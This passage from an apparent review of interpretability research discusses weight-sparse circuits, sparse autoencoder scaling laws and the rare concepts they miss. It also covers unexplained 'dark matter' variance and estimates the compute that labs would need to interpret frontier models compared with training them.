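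They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with every other component frozen at its average activation. At the same overall prediction error, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. When they disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

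The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quote mark, and another records which kind it is. Later, an attention step looks back for the quote mark and copies its kind to the current position, which determines how the string should end. By contrast, Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that a circuit found in 2022 for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each.

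Understanding a circuit this well helps researchers predict a model's errors in a way that a label can't match. In another task, a model must close a list with either one bracket or two, and its circuit computes the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability, so what they learned from the readable model held for ordinary ones.

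In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues but found evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. One possible reason is that the search rewards any small circuit that does the task, whether or not the full model relies on it. Gao and colleagues had already said that freezing components at their average is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would need a stricter one.

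A component can also do one job on the test task and another elsewhere. A 2026 follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, therefore uses an automated pipeline of language models to examine individual weights across all the training data. Gao and colleagues had hoped for this combination of sparse models and automation, because they suspect that automated interpretability is limited more by a lack of good units to analyse than by a lack of labour.

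Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Some of the extra compute is waste that better training methods could remove, such as neurons that stop responding to anything. Much of it comes from the hardware. Graphics chips multiply matrices quickly because they move large solid blocks of numbers at once, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for solid blocks do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think even purpose-built chips couldn't close the gap entirely, because the wiring to route each weight separately takes up space. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

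### Who would pay for it

If each generation of models uses 100 times more training compute than the last, a developer that switched to weight-sparse training on the same budget would be one to one and a half generations behind its competitors. It would still pay 100 to 1,000 times more to serve each customer. No frontier developer is likely to accept that, and Gao and colleagues say it is infeasible to train frontier models this way.

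Guide Labs' approach would take far fewer resources. The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and would be under 1% at frontier scale if the vocabulary stayed the same size. Somebody also has to label the training data. The effect on capability is harder to judge. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute, but those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect. A better comparison, between models trained with and without the module, suggests that any loss in capability doesn't grow with scale.

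A frontier developer could probably afford that, but it would have to commit before an expensive training run, and inspecting the last layer hasn't yet proved a reliable way to control the model. Models of this kind have also been small so far. According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), Steerling-8B was the largest publicly available one in August 2026, and it has about 1/200 as many parameters as people think GPT-4 had in 2023.

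Developers already fund targeted reading of model internals because it works on the models they would build anyway. Anthropic used it in audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The two versions may also be combined. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them, but only for a narrow subject such as deception or refusal. The sparse model would then explain the part of the dense model that matters most, with a fraction of the work needed to explain all of it. In a first trial, on a four-layer dense model, they changed the sparse model's record of which quote mark had opened a string and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of quote mark. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

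## How fast the amount to explain grows

Whether a lab can hold its compute share steady depends partly on $a$, the rate at which the number of items to explain grows with training compute. So far the values of $a$ have come from theory or been chosen for convenience, and experiments provide only indirect evidence. Researchers have measured how the error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) falls as its dictionary grows, how common a concept must be to get its own latent, and what makes up the remaining error. They have much less data on what happens as the subject model grows.

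### OpenAI's scaling law

Most later work starts from OpenAI's 2024 study, in which Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 and a series of smaller models with the same architecture. They used activations from five-sixths of the way through each network, where they expected many features that weren't yet specialised for predicting the next token. They trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens.

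Only 7% of those latents were dead, meaning they didn't fire once in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% died in some of the team's tests. Most of the improvement came from two changes. The team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and it trained the dead latents to reproduce whatever the live ones had missed.

The team then fitted a formula to the error that remains after training, for a dictionary with $n$ latents of which $k$ are active on each token:

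$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\; n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} \;+\; 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

Here $L$ is the fraction of variance left unexplained, or 1 minus the FVE. The numbers are rounded from the team's fit for GPT-4.

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. Nearly all of the shrinking comes from the $0.042 \ln k$ in the exponent, so extra latents reduce the term faster when the SAE may use more of them at once. The term falls as $n^{-0.16}$ with 32 active latents and as $n^{-0.22}$ with 128.

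The second term doesn't depend on $n$, so adding latents can't reduce the error below it. With 16 million latents and 32 active, the first term is about 0.10 and the second about 0.20. Halving the first term would take some 70 times as many latents, or about 1.2 billion, and would only reduce the total error from 30% to 25%. These figures come from the formula and assume a fully trained SAE, but the team couldn't train the 16-million-latent one to convergence. Letting more latents be active lowers the second term only slightly, to about 0.18 with 128 active.

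Gao and colleagues weren't sure at first that there should be a floor, but the formula fitted much better with one. They suggest that the floor exists because activations contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features. In the extreme case this could be plain noise, which even a very large dictionary can hardly compress. Noise would leave nothing to explain, but if the floor comes from structure that the model uses, this method can't capture a fifth of the variance with a dictionary of any size.

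The most direct evidence on $a$ comes from comparing subject models. With 32 active latents throughout, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error also fell more slowly as latents were added. Because of this slower fall, $a$ depends on how much error one tolerates, and a stricter standard requires the dictionary to grow faster with the model. If error falls as $n^{-0.18}$ in a small model and as $n^{-0.16}$ in a large one, halving it takes 47 times as many latents in the small model and 76 times as many in the large one, a ratio of 1.6. Cutting the error to a quarter takes about 2,200 times as many in the small model and 5,800 times as many in the large one, a ratio of 2.6.

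The study shows the direction of this effect but not its size, because it didn't calculate a growth rate against training compute. It also found that many of a latent's activations didn't yet fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4.

### What the missing part is worth

A figure like 30% of variance is hard to judge by itself. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced each activation at the layer they had studied in GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured how well the altered model predicted text.

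The common way to score this test compares the result with setting the whole layer to zero. The 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on that scale, but zeroing a layer damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The team preferred to measure how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to predict text as well as the altered GPT-4 did. It would need 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

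Prediction error falls slowly as training compute grows, so a tenfold cut in compute reduces accuracy fairly modestly. The result therefore doesn't mean that the SAE explained 10% of GPT-4. Still, what the SAE missed at one layer reduced GPT-4's prediction error as much as the last 90% of its training compute did. That is about the shortfall Pfau imagined for a moderately successful outcome of automated interpretability.

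The 10% figure is generous in one respect, because the test used the latents' true strengths instead of strengths predicted from explanations. The team also ran the harsher test on GPT-2 small, a much weaker model. They automatically generated an explanation of each latent as a set of short word patterns, predicted the latent's strength from those patterns alone, and rebuilt the activations from the predictions. The result beat an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent words, which is a weak baseline. Larger dictionaries did better, as did those with fewer active latents.

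If each new model came with a dictionary that reached the 10% mark, the readable version of the frontier model would stay tenfold behind the real one, which would count as keeping pace on at least one measure. But Gao and colleagues report the figure for only one SAE on one model, so there is no trend to extrapolate. They also trained the SAE on passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

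### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. The share of dead latents rose from 2% to 35% to 65%, leaving roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live ones. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents.

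They then picked 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each one they counted how often its name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data, and checked whether the dictionary had a latent for it. Common elements nearly always had one and rare elements mostly didn't. The same pattern held in the other categories, and at all three sizes the crossover came at about the same place. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency was

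$$f \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

or slightly less.

By this rule, a lab would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have an even chance of finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is around 80 times as many as Anthropic had. If 65% of the latents died again, the lab would have to train almost 3 billion. The model could still have learned the concept, because it would appear 10,000 times in a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

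A combination of latents can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which would together pick out New York City. But someone searching the labels for New York City would find nothing, and someone monitoring for a rare and dangerous concept would have the same problem. The team thought its list of features was probably orders of magnitude too short, even for the single layer it studied.

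The rule also suggests a value for $a$. Suppose a model has to see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it. With ten times more training text, it can then learn concepts ten times rarer, and a dictionary needs ten times more live latents to include them. If training text grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, $a$ is about 0.5. The quantization model gave 0.46 by a similar argument.

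*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with a different argument. Theory and some experiments on memorisation suggest that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of its width, the length of its activations. The number of parameters in a layer also grows with the square of the width, so features would grow in proportion to parameters, which again makes $a$ about 0.5. The post's guess for Sonnet's width is about 8,200, and the square of that is 67 million. Nobody knows the constant of proportionality, so 67 million isn't an estimate of how many features Sonnet has, but it makes 12 million look like an undercount.

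These arguments are all about concepts that appear in text at some frequency, such as elements and cities. They don't cover how many plans, strategies or habits of reasoning a model learns as it grows.

### Why counting latents doesn't count features

Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle-sized one, and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific. Bricken and colleagues had named this pattern feature splitting in their 2023 work on a one-layer model. A bigger dictionary also has latents for concepts that a smaller one misses. For example, both of the larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes near the San Francisco latents, and the smallest had none.

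When a dictionary grows elevenfold, some of the new latents capture features that the smaller dictionary missed, and others split existing latents more finely. These splits may reflect real distinctions that the model makes, or they may appear because narrower latents reduce the SAE's training penalty. The training process provides no criterion for when to stop splitting. Counting latents can therefore overstate the number of features a model has, but it can also understate it, as the missing boroughs and streets of London show.

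Splitting may not make it much harder to keep pace. An explainer that already has a good label for San Francisco can use it to help label the eleven narrower latents, or could label them as a group if nobody needed the detail. But splitting makes the number of labelled latents a poor measure of progress, since a lab could multiply that number without learning much about the model. The theoretical arguments for an $a$ of 0.5 have a similar weakness, because they also rely on a count that depends on how finely things are divided.

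### Dark matter

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAE error. They call the variance an SAE fails to explain "dark matter." They ran the open-weight models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B over 300 passages of text, and used linear regression to predict each SAE's error from the original activation. The regression would have failed if the error were random noise.

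It did surprisingly well, predicting between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error, depending on the SAE. It also predicted between 15% and 72% of the error itself, typically about half. A small SAE's errors were a good guide to a large one's, because adding latents improved the reconstruction everywhere but left mostly the same tokens hardest to reconstruct.

Engels and colleagues split the unexplained variance into three parts. Some of it comes from ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn. Some is linearly predictable from the activation, but by their extrapolation it would persist in even a very large dictionary. The rest they call nonlinear error, and they measure it as

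$$1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

where $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, $B$ is the best linear predictor of the error, and $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that the sum accounts for.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while the dictionary grew by orders of magnitude, so all of the improvement came from the other two parts of the error. This looks a lot like the floor in OpenAI's formula. In the other layers studied, however, the nonlinear error fell somewhat.

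A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left about 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for an SAE trained on the linear error. The first SAE's latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear error may differ in kind from the linear error.

The more important test was putting each part of the error back into the model. Restoring the nonlinear error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size. This is evidence against the floor being noise, since the later layers use it.

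Two attempts to shrink the nonlinear error had limited success. A better method for choosing which latents should be active cut the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Predictions from SAEs on earlier parts of the network explained 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues conclude that there is still room to make SAEs better, "not just bigger". The number of latents may therefore be the wrong quantity to extrapolate, because if part of what a model computes never fits into a dictionary of sparse directions, no value of $a$ describes how long it would take to explain the whole model.

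### Curved features

Dictionaries may handle feature manifolds badly. A feature manifold is a concept that the model stores as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. A model might place the days of the week around a circle, for instance. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points around a circle. Each latent covered one arc, and adding latents shortened the arcs and lowered the loss a little. Someone reading the largest dictionary would therefore have counted 24 features instead of one.

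Tiling becomes a problem when it uses latents that could have represented other features. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training puts each one wherever it reduces the loss most. If each additional tile on a common manifold keeps reducing the loss slightly, the SAE may go on tiling that manifold and never learn the rare features.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath made this precise by borrowing a model of how neural networks allocate capacity. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when it gets $m$ latents. The number of distinct features that a dictionary of $N$ latents finds is then

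$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta \\ N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha \end{cases}$$

When $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, a fixed share of new latents goes to new features, so the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. When $\beta$ is smaller, that share falls towards zero. In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, nearly all the latents went to a single manifold, and a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

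Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on two numbers that nobody has measured directly. To estimate $\beta$, the team trained SAEs on artificial shapes. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres without the loss levelling off. But when a feature's strength varied as well as its position, which is probably more realistic, SAEs used only about two latents per dimension. The team considers this the best argument that manifolds aren't a serious problem.

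The evidence for $\alpha$ comes from how often latents fire. In two SAEs for Gemma 2, firing frequency fell with rank as a power of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath take this to mean an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, but this seems to be a mistake. The power in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and put SAEs safely on the good side. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured steeper slopes of $-1.0$ to $-1.2$ in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, which would make $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.2. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath also consider a more speculative estimate based on the scaling exponents of language models, which gives values from 0.07 to 0.34.

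Together, these estimates suggest a milder problem than the simulation does. Even with the pessimistic $\beta$ of 0.05 and the highest of the speculative values for $\alpha$, 0.34, the number of features found grows as $N^{0.78}$. Finding ten times as many features would take about 19 times as many latents, so SAEs would become less efficient as they grow but would still find many more features. However, the estimates of $\alpha$ from firing rates are circular, because they treat each latent as a feature, which would be wrong if SAEs were tiling manifolds.

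Latents that tile the same small surface should point in almost the same direction, which can be checked directly. In the Gemma SAEs the team examined, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour that close, and in the dictionary where the team checked further, the neighbour was always dead. These SAEs therefore showed no sign of mass tiling. In an older vision network, a meaningful fraction of latents did have near-identical neighbours, though these may just have been duplicates.

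### The law changes from layer to layer

OpenAI fitted its formula at a single depth. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted it at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 publicly released SAEs. The exponent on dictionary size varied a lot with depth. It started high at the first layers, dropped in the middle of the network, and peaked again about five-sixths of the way through, at a value within about 0.03 of OpenAI's.

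That is reassuring about OpenAI's number, but less so about whether it applies to other layers. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma, OpenAI measured one of the depths at which extra latents help most. They would help less in the middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues expected the interesting abstract features and did their own work.

Zaher and colleagues attribute the variation to the shape of the activations. They estimated each layer's curvature and its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways the activations vary around a typical point. Across the 42 layers of the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent. Because curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real models, the team also built 150 artificial surfaces to vary them separately. On surfaces with higher dimension, error fell more slowly as dictionaries grew. Surfaces with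 higher curvature left more error at the largest dictionary size tested, and completely flat surfaces left essentially none. This is because a sum of a few straight directions lies in a flat space, and a curved surface bends away from it.

The evidence from real models has weak points. At most layers, the team fit a slope through SAEs of only two sizes, and the larger SAEs had trained on different amounts of data. It could estimate a floor at only six layers. With only two models, the team can't show whether curvature increases with scale, which one would need to know to predict the floor in a frontier model.

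Depth also affects $a$ in a simpler way, because larger models have more layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42. Going by those two models, the extra layers alone would add about 0.16 to $a$ if every layer needed its own dictionary. That estimate is probably too high, because each layer passes most of its activation on to the next, so neighbouring dictionaries would largely repeat each other.

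### Larger models aren't easier to read

A larger model has more units to explain, but each might be easier to understand, because the model could have room to give each feature its own neuron instead of packing several together. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image-recognition networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

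Researchers showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. Random guessing would score 50%. With real photographs as examples, people scored around 80% for all nine networks, and neither more parameters nor more training data raised the scores. If anything, scores were slightly lower for two of the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Scores also dropped sharply when the test used images closer to the middle of a unit's activation range, so 80% overstates how well people understood any of these networks.

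The study tested raw units rather than SAE latents, in vision networks that varied 13-fold in size, so it is weak evidence about language models with a trillion parameters. But it suggests that the difficulty of explaining each unit changes slowly with model size. If so, the problem is mostly the number of units, and automation is better at handling more units than harder ones. However, Bills and colleagues found that explanation scores for neurons fall sharply as the model being explained grows, which suggests the opposite, at least for language models.

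### Measurements from 2026 and a rough value for $a$

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (November 2026) published one of the few comparisons across subject sizes, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. On their main subject, Llama 3.1 8B, they trained SAEs with 16,000 to 128,000 latents to find out how much distinct text an SAE needs. The amount grew roughly in proportion to the number of latents, from 20 million activations for the smallest SAE to 160 million for the largest. Templeton and colleagues had expected proportional growth. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had found that training tokens grew more slowly, as $n^{0.65}$ for $n$ latents, but said this couldn't last because each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

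Koriagin and colleagues also trained dictionaries of the same size, 32,000 latents, on three Qwen3 models. The dictionaries explained 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model, with the middle model in between. The unexplained share of the variance thus grew by about a quarter while the parameter count grew almost fivefold.

How many more latents would the 8-billion-parameter model need to catch up? The answer depends almost entirely on whether there is a floor:

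- Without a floor, error keeps falling as $n^{-0.16}$. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports this rate for transcoders with 8,000 to 33,000 latents, from a fit with no floor in it. The larger Qwen model would then need about 4 times more latents. With parameters growing as the square root of compute, $a$ is about 0.47.
- With a floor, the improvement runs out. On Llama, Koriagin and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 76% on the variance that any dictionary could explain with 32 active latents. If Qwen's dictionaries improved with size in the same way, the larger model would need about 67 times more latents, and $a$ would be about 1.4. If the gap between the two Qwen models had been one percentage point wider, no dictionary could have closed it.

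Neither figure deserves much weight, because both come from one comparison with a single training run at each setting, and the Llama formula may not hold for other models. Model family also matters as much as size. A dictionary of the same size explained only 68.1% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B is larger than the gap between Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3 model.

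| Quantity | Best figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How error falls with dictionary size, at fixed sparsity | $n^{-0.16}$ to $n^{-0.22}$ | Measured on GPT-4; similar rates in Gemma's later layers and in transcoders |
| Variance that no dictionary explains, with 32 active latents | 20% (GPT-4), 24% (Llama 3.1 8B) | Extrapolated from fitted formulas |
| Live latents needed to find a concept | About 1 divided by its frequency | Measured on Claude 3 Sonnet, for four kinds of concept |
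| Distinct activations needed for training | In proportion to dictionary size | Measured on Llama 3.1 8B, up to 128,000 latents |
| Features found by $N$ latents | $N^{0.78}$ to $N$ | A model with guessed inputs |
| Growth in latents needed with training compute ($a$) | 0.5 to 1.4 | Guessed, from theory and one comparison |

The range in the last row is wide enough to support either side of the dispute. Suppose each model explains its own latents, so that $b$ is 0.5. If training compute then grows 100-fold, the compute share stays about the same when $a$ is 0.47 and grows about 50-fold when $a$ is 1.4. Narrowing the range would require training dictionaries of many sizes on each of several models from one family, and making them large enough to show whether the error levels off. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on Llama but of only one size on the Qwen models.

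## What interpretation costs compared with training

To explain a model with dictionaries, a lab runs the model over text to produce activations, trains the dictionaries, has an explainer label the latents, and traces how the latents combine into circuits. Training the dictionaries takes most of the compute, and its share grows fastest as models get larger. Circuit tracing takes little compute but a lot of human time.

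Based on published figures, a useful but very incomplete map of a model takes about 0.5% to 15% of the compute used to train it. A complete map could take anywhere from a similar share to hundreds of times the training compute, depending on how many concepts the model represents.

### Producing the activations

Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B is a good test case because Google DeepMind has published how much compute it used to train a full set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs trained at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at a few layers of the 27B version. The main release had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Including variants with different numbers of active latents, the team released over 2,000 SAEs.

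Gemma Scope used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind's public announcement of the project (2024) puts this at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute. Training GPT-3 took about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations (single additions or multiplications), so these figures imply about $4.2 \times 10^{23}$ for Gemma 2 9B. The compute shares for Gemma 2 9B below use this estimate.

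Very little of the 15% went to producing activations. Running a model on a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a third of the 6 that training takes. No SAE in the project trained on more than 16 billion tokens, whereas Gemma 2 9B must have trained on nearly 8 trillion. Producing activations for 16 billion tokens therefore takes about 0.07% of the model's training compute. The lab needs to do this only once, however many layers it studies. *Circuit Tracing* notes that collecting activations from every layer takes the same number of operations as collecting them from one, although it moves far more data.

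Storing the activations is harder. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens of activations from one place in the network fill about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) of disk. The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, which Google DeepMind compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. But Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. Storing them also let the team retrain SAEs with new settings. A lab that knew the right settings in advance could skip the storage and train on activations as the model produced them.

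### Training the dictionaries

An SAE with $n$ latents, trained on activations that are $d$ numbers long, has about $2nd$ weights. As with a language model, training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, so with $T$ tokens

$$\text{training compute} \approx 12 \, n \, d \, T$$

For Gemma 2 9B, $d$ is 3,584. An SAE with 131,000 latents that trains on 8 billion tokens takes about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 0.01% of the model's training compute. Training one for each of the 42 layers would take about 0.45%. Gemma Scope's total reached 15% because it includes SAEs at three places per layer, about five variants of each, and some SAEs with a million latents.

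Larger dictionaries also need more text, so training compute grows faster than the number of latents, $n$. If tokens grow as $n^{0.65}$, the rate Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4, compute grows as $n^{1.65}$, and ten times as many latents take about 45 times as much compute. If tokens grow in proportion to $n$, as Koriagin and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B, compute grows as $n^2$, and ten times as many latents take 100 times as much.

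Better software can reduce the computation needed to train an SAE. Almost all latents are zero for any one token, so most of the calculations in training can skip them. The exception is the encoder's first multiplication, which has to check every latent to find the active ones. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the zeros and calculated that it could reduce computation by up to a factor of six. Even so, they had to split their 16-million-latent SAE into 512 parts across their hardware.

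Skipping zeros reduces the compute but leaves the exponent at 1.65 or 2. To lower the exponent, an SAE would have to find the active latents without checking all of them. Gao and colleagues suggested borrowing the mixture-of-experts design from language models, so that each activation goes to only a small part of the dictionary. They expected this to make much larger SAEs possible.

### What extra compute buys

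Gao and colleagues also measured the lowest error an SAE could reach with a given amount of compute, whether or not it had finished improving. For GPT-4 they fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 \, C^{-0.084}$$

Here $L$ is the fraction of variance left unexplained at one layer, and $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Only the second term shrinks as compute grows, and halving it takes $2^{1/0.084}$, or about 3,800, times as much compute.

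| Compute spent on one layer, relative to GPT-4's pretraining | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 24% |
| 3.8% | 16% |
| 100% | 15% |
| 147 times | 13% |

The second term halves from the first row to the second, and again from the second to the fourth. A lab that spent GPT-4's entire pretraining budget on one layer would still leave about 15% of the variance unexplained.

The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the data, because the SAEs used for the fit were trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The fit's floor of 9% is also doubtful, because OpenAI's other formula, which predicts error from the number of latents, has a floor of about 20% with 32 active latents and 16% with 512. Both formulas describe the same model, so at least one of the floors must be wrong.

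Gao and colleagues themselves call this way of measuring progress "arguably unprincipled". People train an SAE for its latents and have little use for its reconstructions, whereas they train a language model for its predictions. A larger dictionary can more easily reach a lower error without having better latents. But extra compute does help find rarer concepts. By the rule that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with ten times as many live latents has an even chance of containing concepts about ten times rarer. That takes 45 to 100 times the compute, but the gain is much larger than the error suggests.

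### Dictionary training in the growth model

Dictionary training does worse than labelling in the growth model, because its cost per latent also depends on the size of the dictionary. With $n$ growing as $C^a$ and tokens as $n^{0.65}$, training one layer's dictionary takes compute proportional to

$$C^{1.65a} \times d$$

where $C$ is now the subject model's training compute. Suppose developers make models wider and deeper in equal proportion. The number of parameters then grows as $d^3$, and since it also grows as the square root of $C$, both the width $d$ and the number of layers grow as $C^{1/6}$. The table gives the change in dictionary training's compute share when training compute rises 100-fold. The two values of $a$ are the ends of the range that current evidence allows.

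| $a$ | Tokens needed grow as | Share for one layer | Share for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $n^{0.65}$ | About the same | 2 times higher |
| 0.5 | $n$ | 2 times higher | 5 times higher |
| 1.4 | $n^{0.65}$ | 900 times higher | 1,900 times higher |
| 1.4 | $n$ | 8,600 times higher | 18,500 times higher |

With the optimistic $a$ of 0.5, a lab could tolerate this growth for some time. If one modest SAE per layer takes 0.45% of training compute today, that share would rise about fivefold with each 100-fold increase, to about 2% after one and about 10% after two. With an $a$ of 1.4, the SAEs for the next generation would already take more than eight times as much compute as training the model.

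### Dictionaries that span layers

Separate SAEs for each layer don't show how one layer's latents affect the next layer, so Anthropic trains cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training a transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B on 3 billion tokens would take $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 3,844 hours on one H100 chip running at half its peak speed. That is about 1.6% of the model's training compute. Training an SAE with 131,000 latents on each layer would give about as many latents in total and take 0.45% of the model's training compute.

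The difference comes from the number of weights. In a 42-layer model, a latent in the first layer needs 42 sets of output weights, one for each layer, and the average latent needs about 21. The transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would therefore have about 400 billion weights, more than 40 times as many as the model itself. If a model had twice as many layers and the same number of latents per layer, its transcoder would need about four times as many weights.

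Anthropic suggested that skipping inactive latents could cut the operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but hadn't written code for this purpose. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that a version of OpenAI's code achieved much of this saving, so compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The code doesn't reduce the memory needed for the weights, so the team split them across many chips. The team also started each multi-layer dictionary from latents it had already trained on single layers, leaving out near-duplicates.

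Even with these savings, the team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The three larger models got dictionaries that span four chosen layers. The release also has single-layer SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), this work on models of no more than 27 billion parameters involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion weights.

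The extra compute doesn't guarantee an accurate account of the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a toy model whose real workings are known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. This matched the toy model's behaviour but not the steps that produced it, and the usual penalty on active latents encouraged the mismatch. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of something similar in real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

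### Labelling the latents

Labelling is cheap by comparison. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the labelling pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, worked out the cost from the prices AI companies were then charging for access to their models:

| Step | Tokens read and written per latent | Dollars per million latents, GPT-4o mini | Dollars per million latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
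|---|---|---|---|
| Write a label | 963 and 30 | 160 | 3,400 |
| Test it by sorting five snippets | 778 and 12 | 125 | 2,540 |
| Test it by predicting activations on five snippets, as OpenAI did in 2023 | 24,075 and 1,598 | 4,700 | 96,000 |

The sorting test costs about 38 times less than OpenAI's 2023 method. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and testing 1.5 million latents in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later put the price at $200 per million labels with Llama 3.1 70B. At that rate, labelling the 12 million live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would cost $2,400, while a person would need about a million hours to label them.

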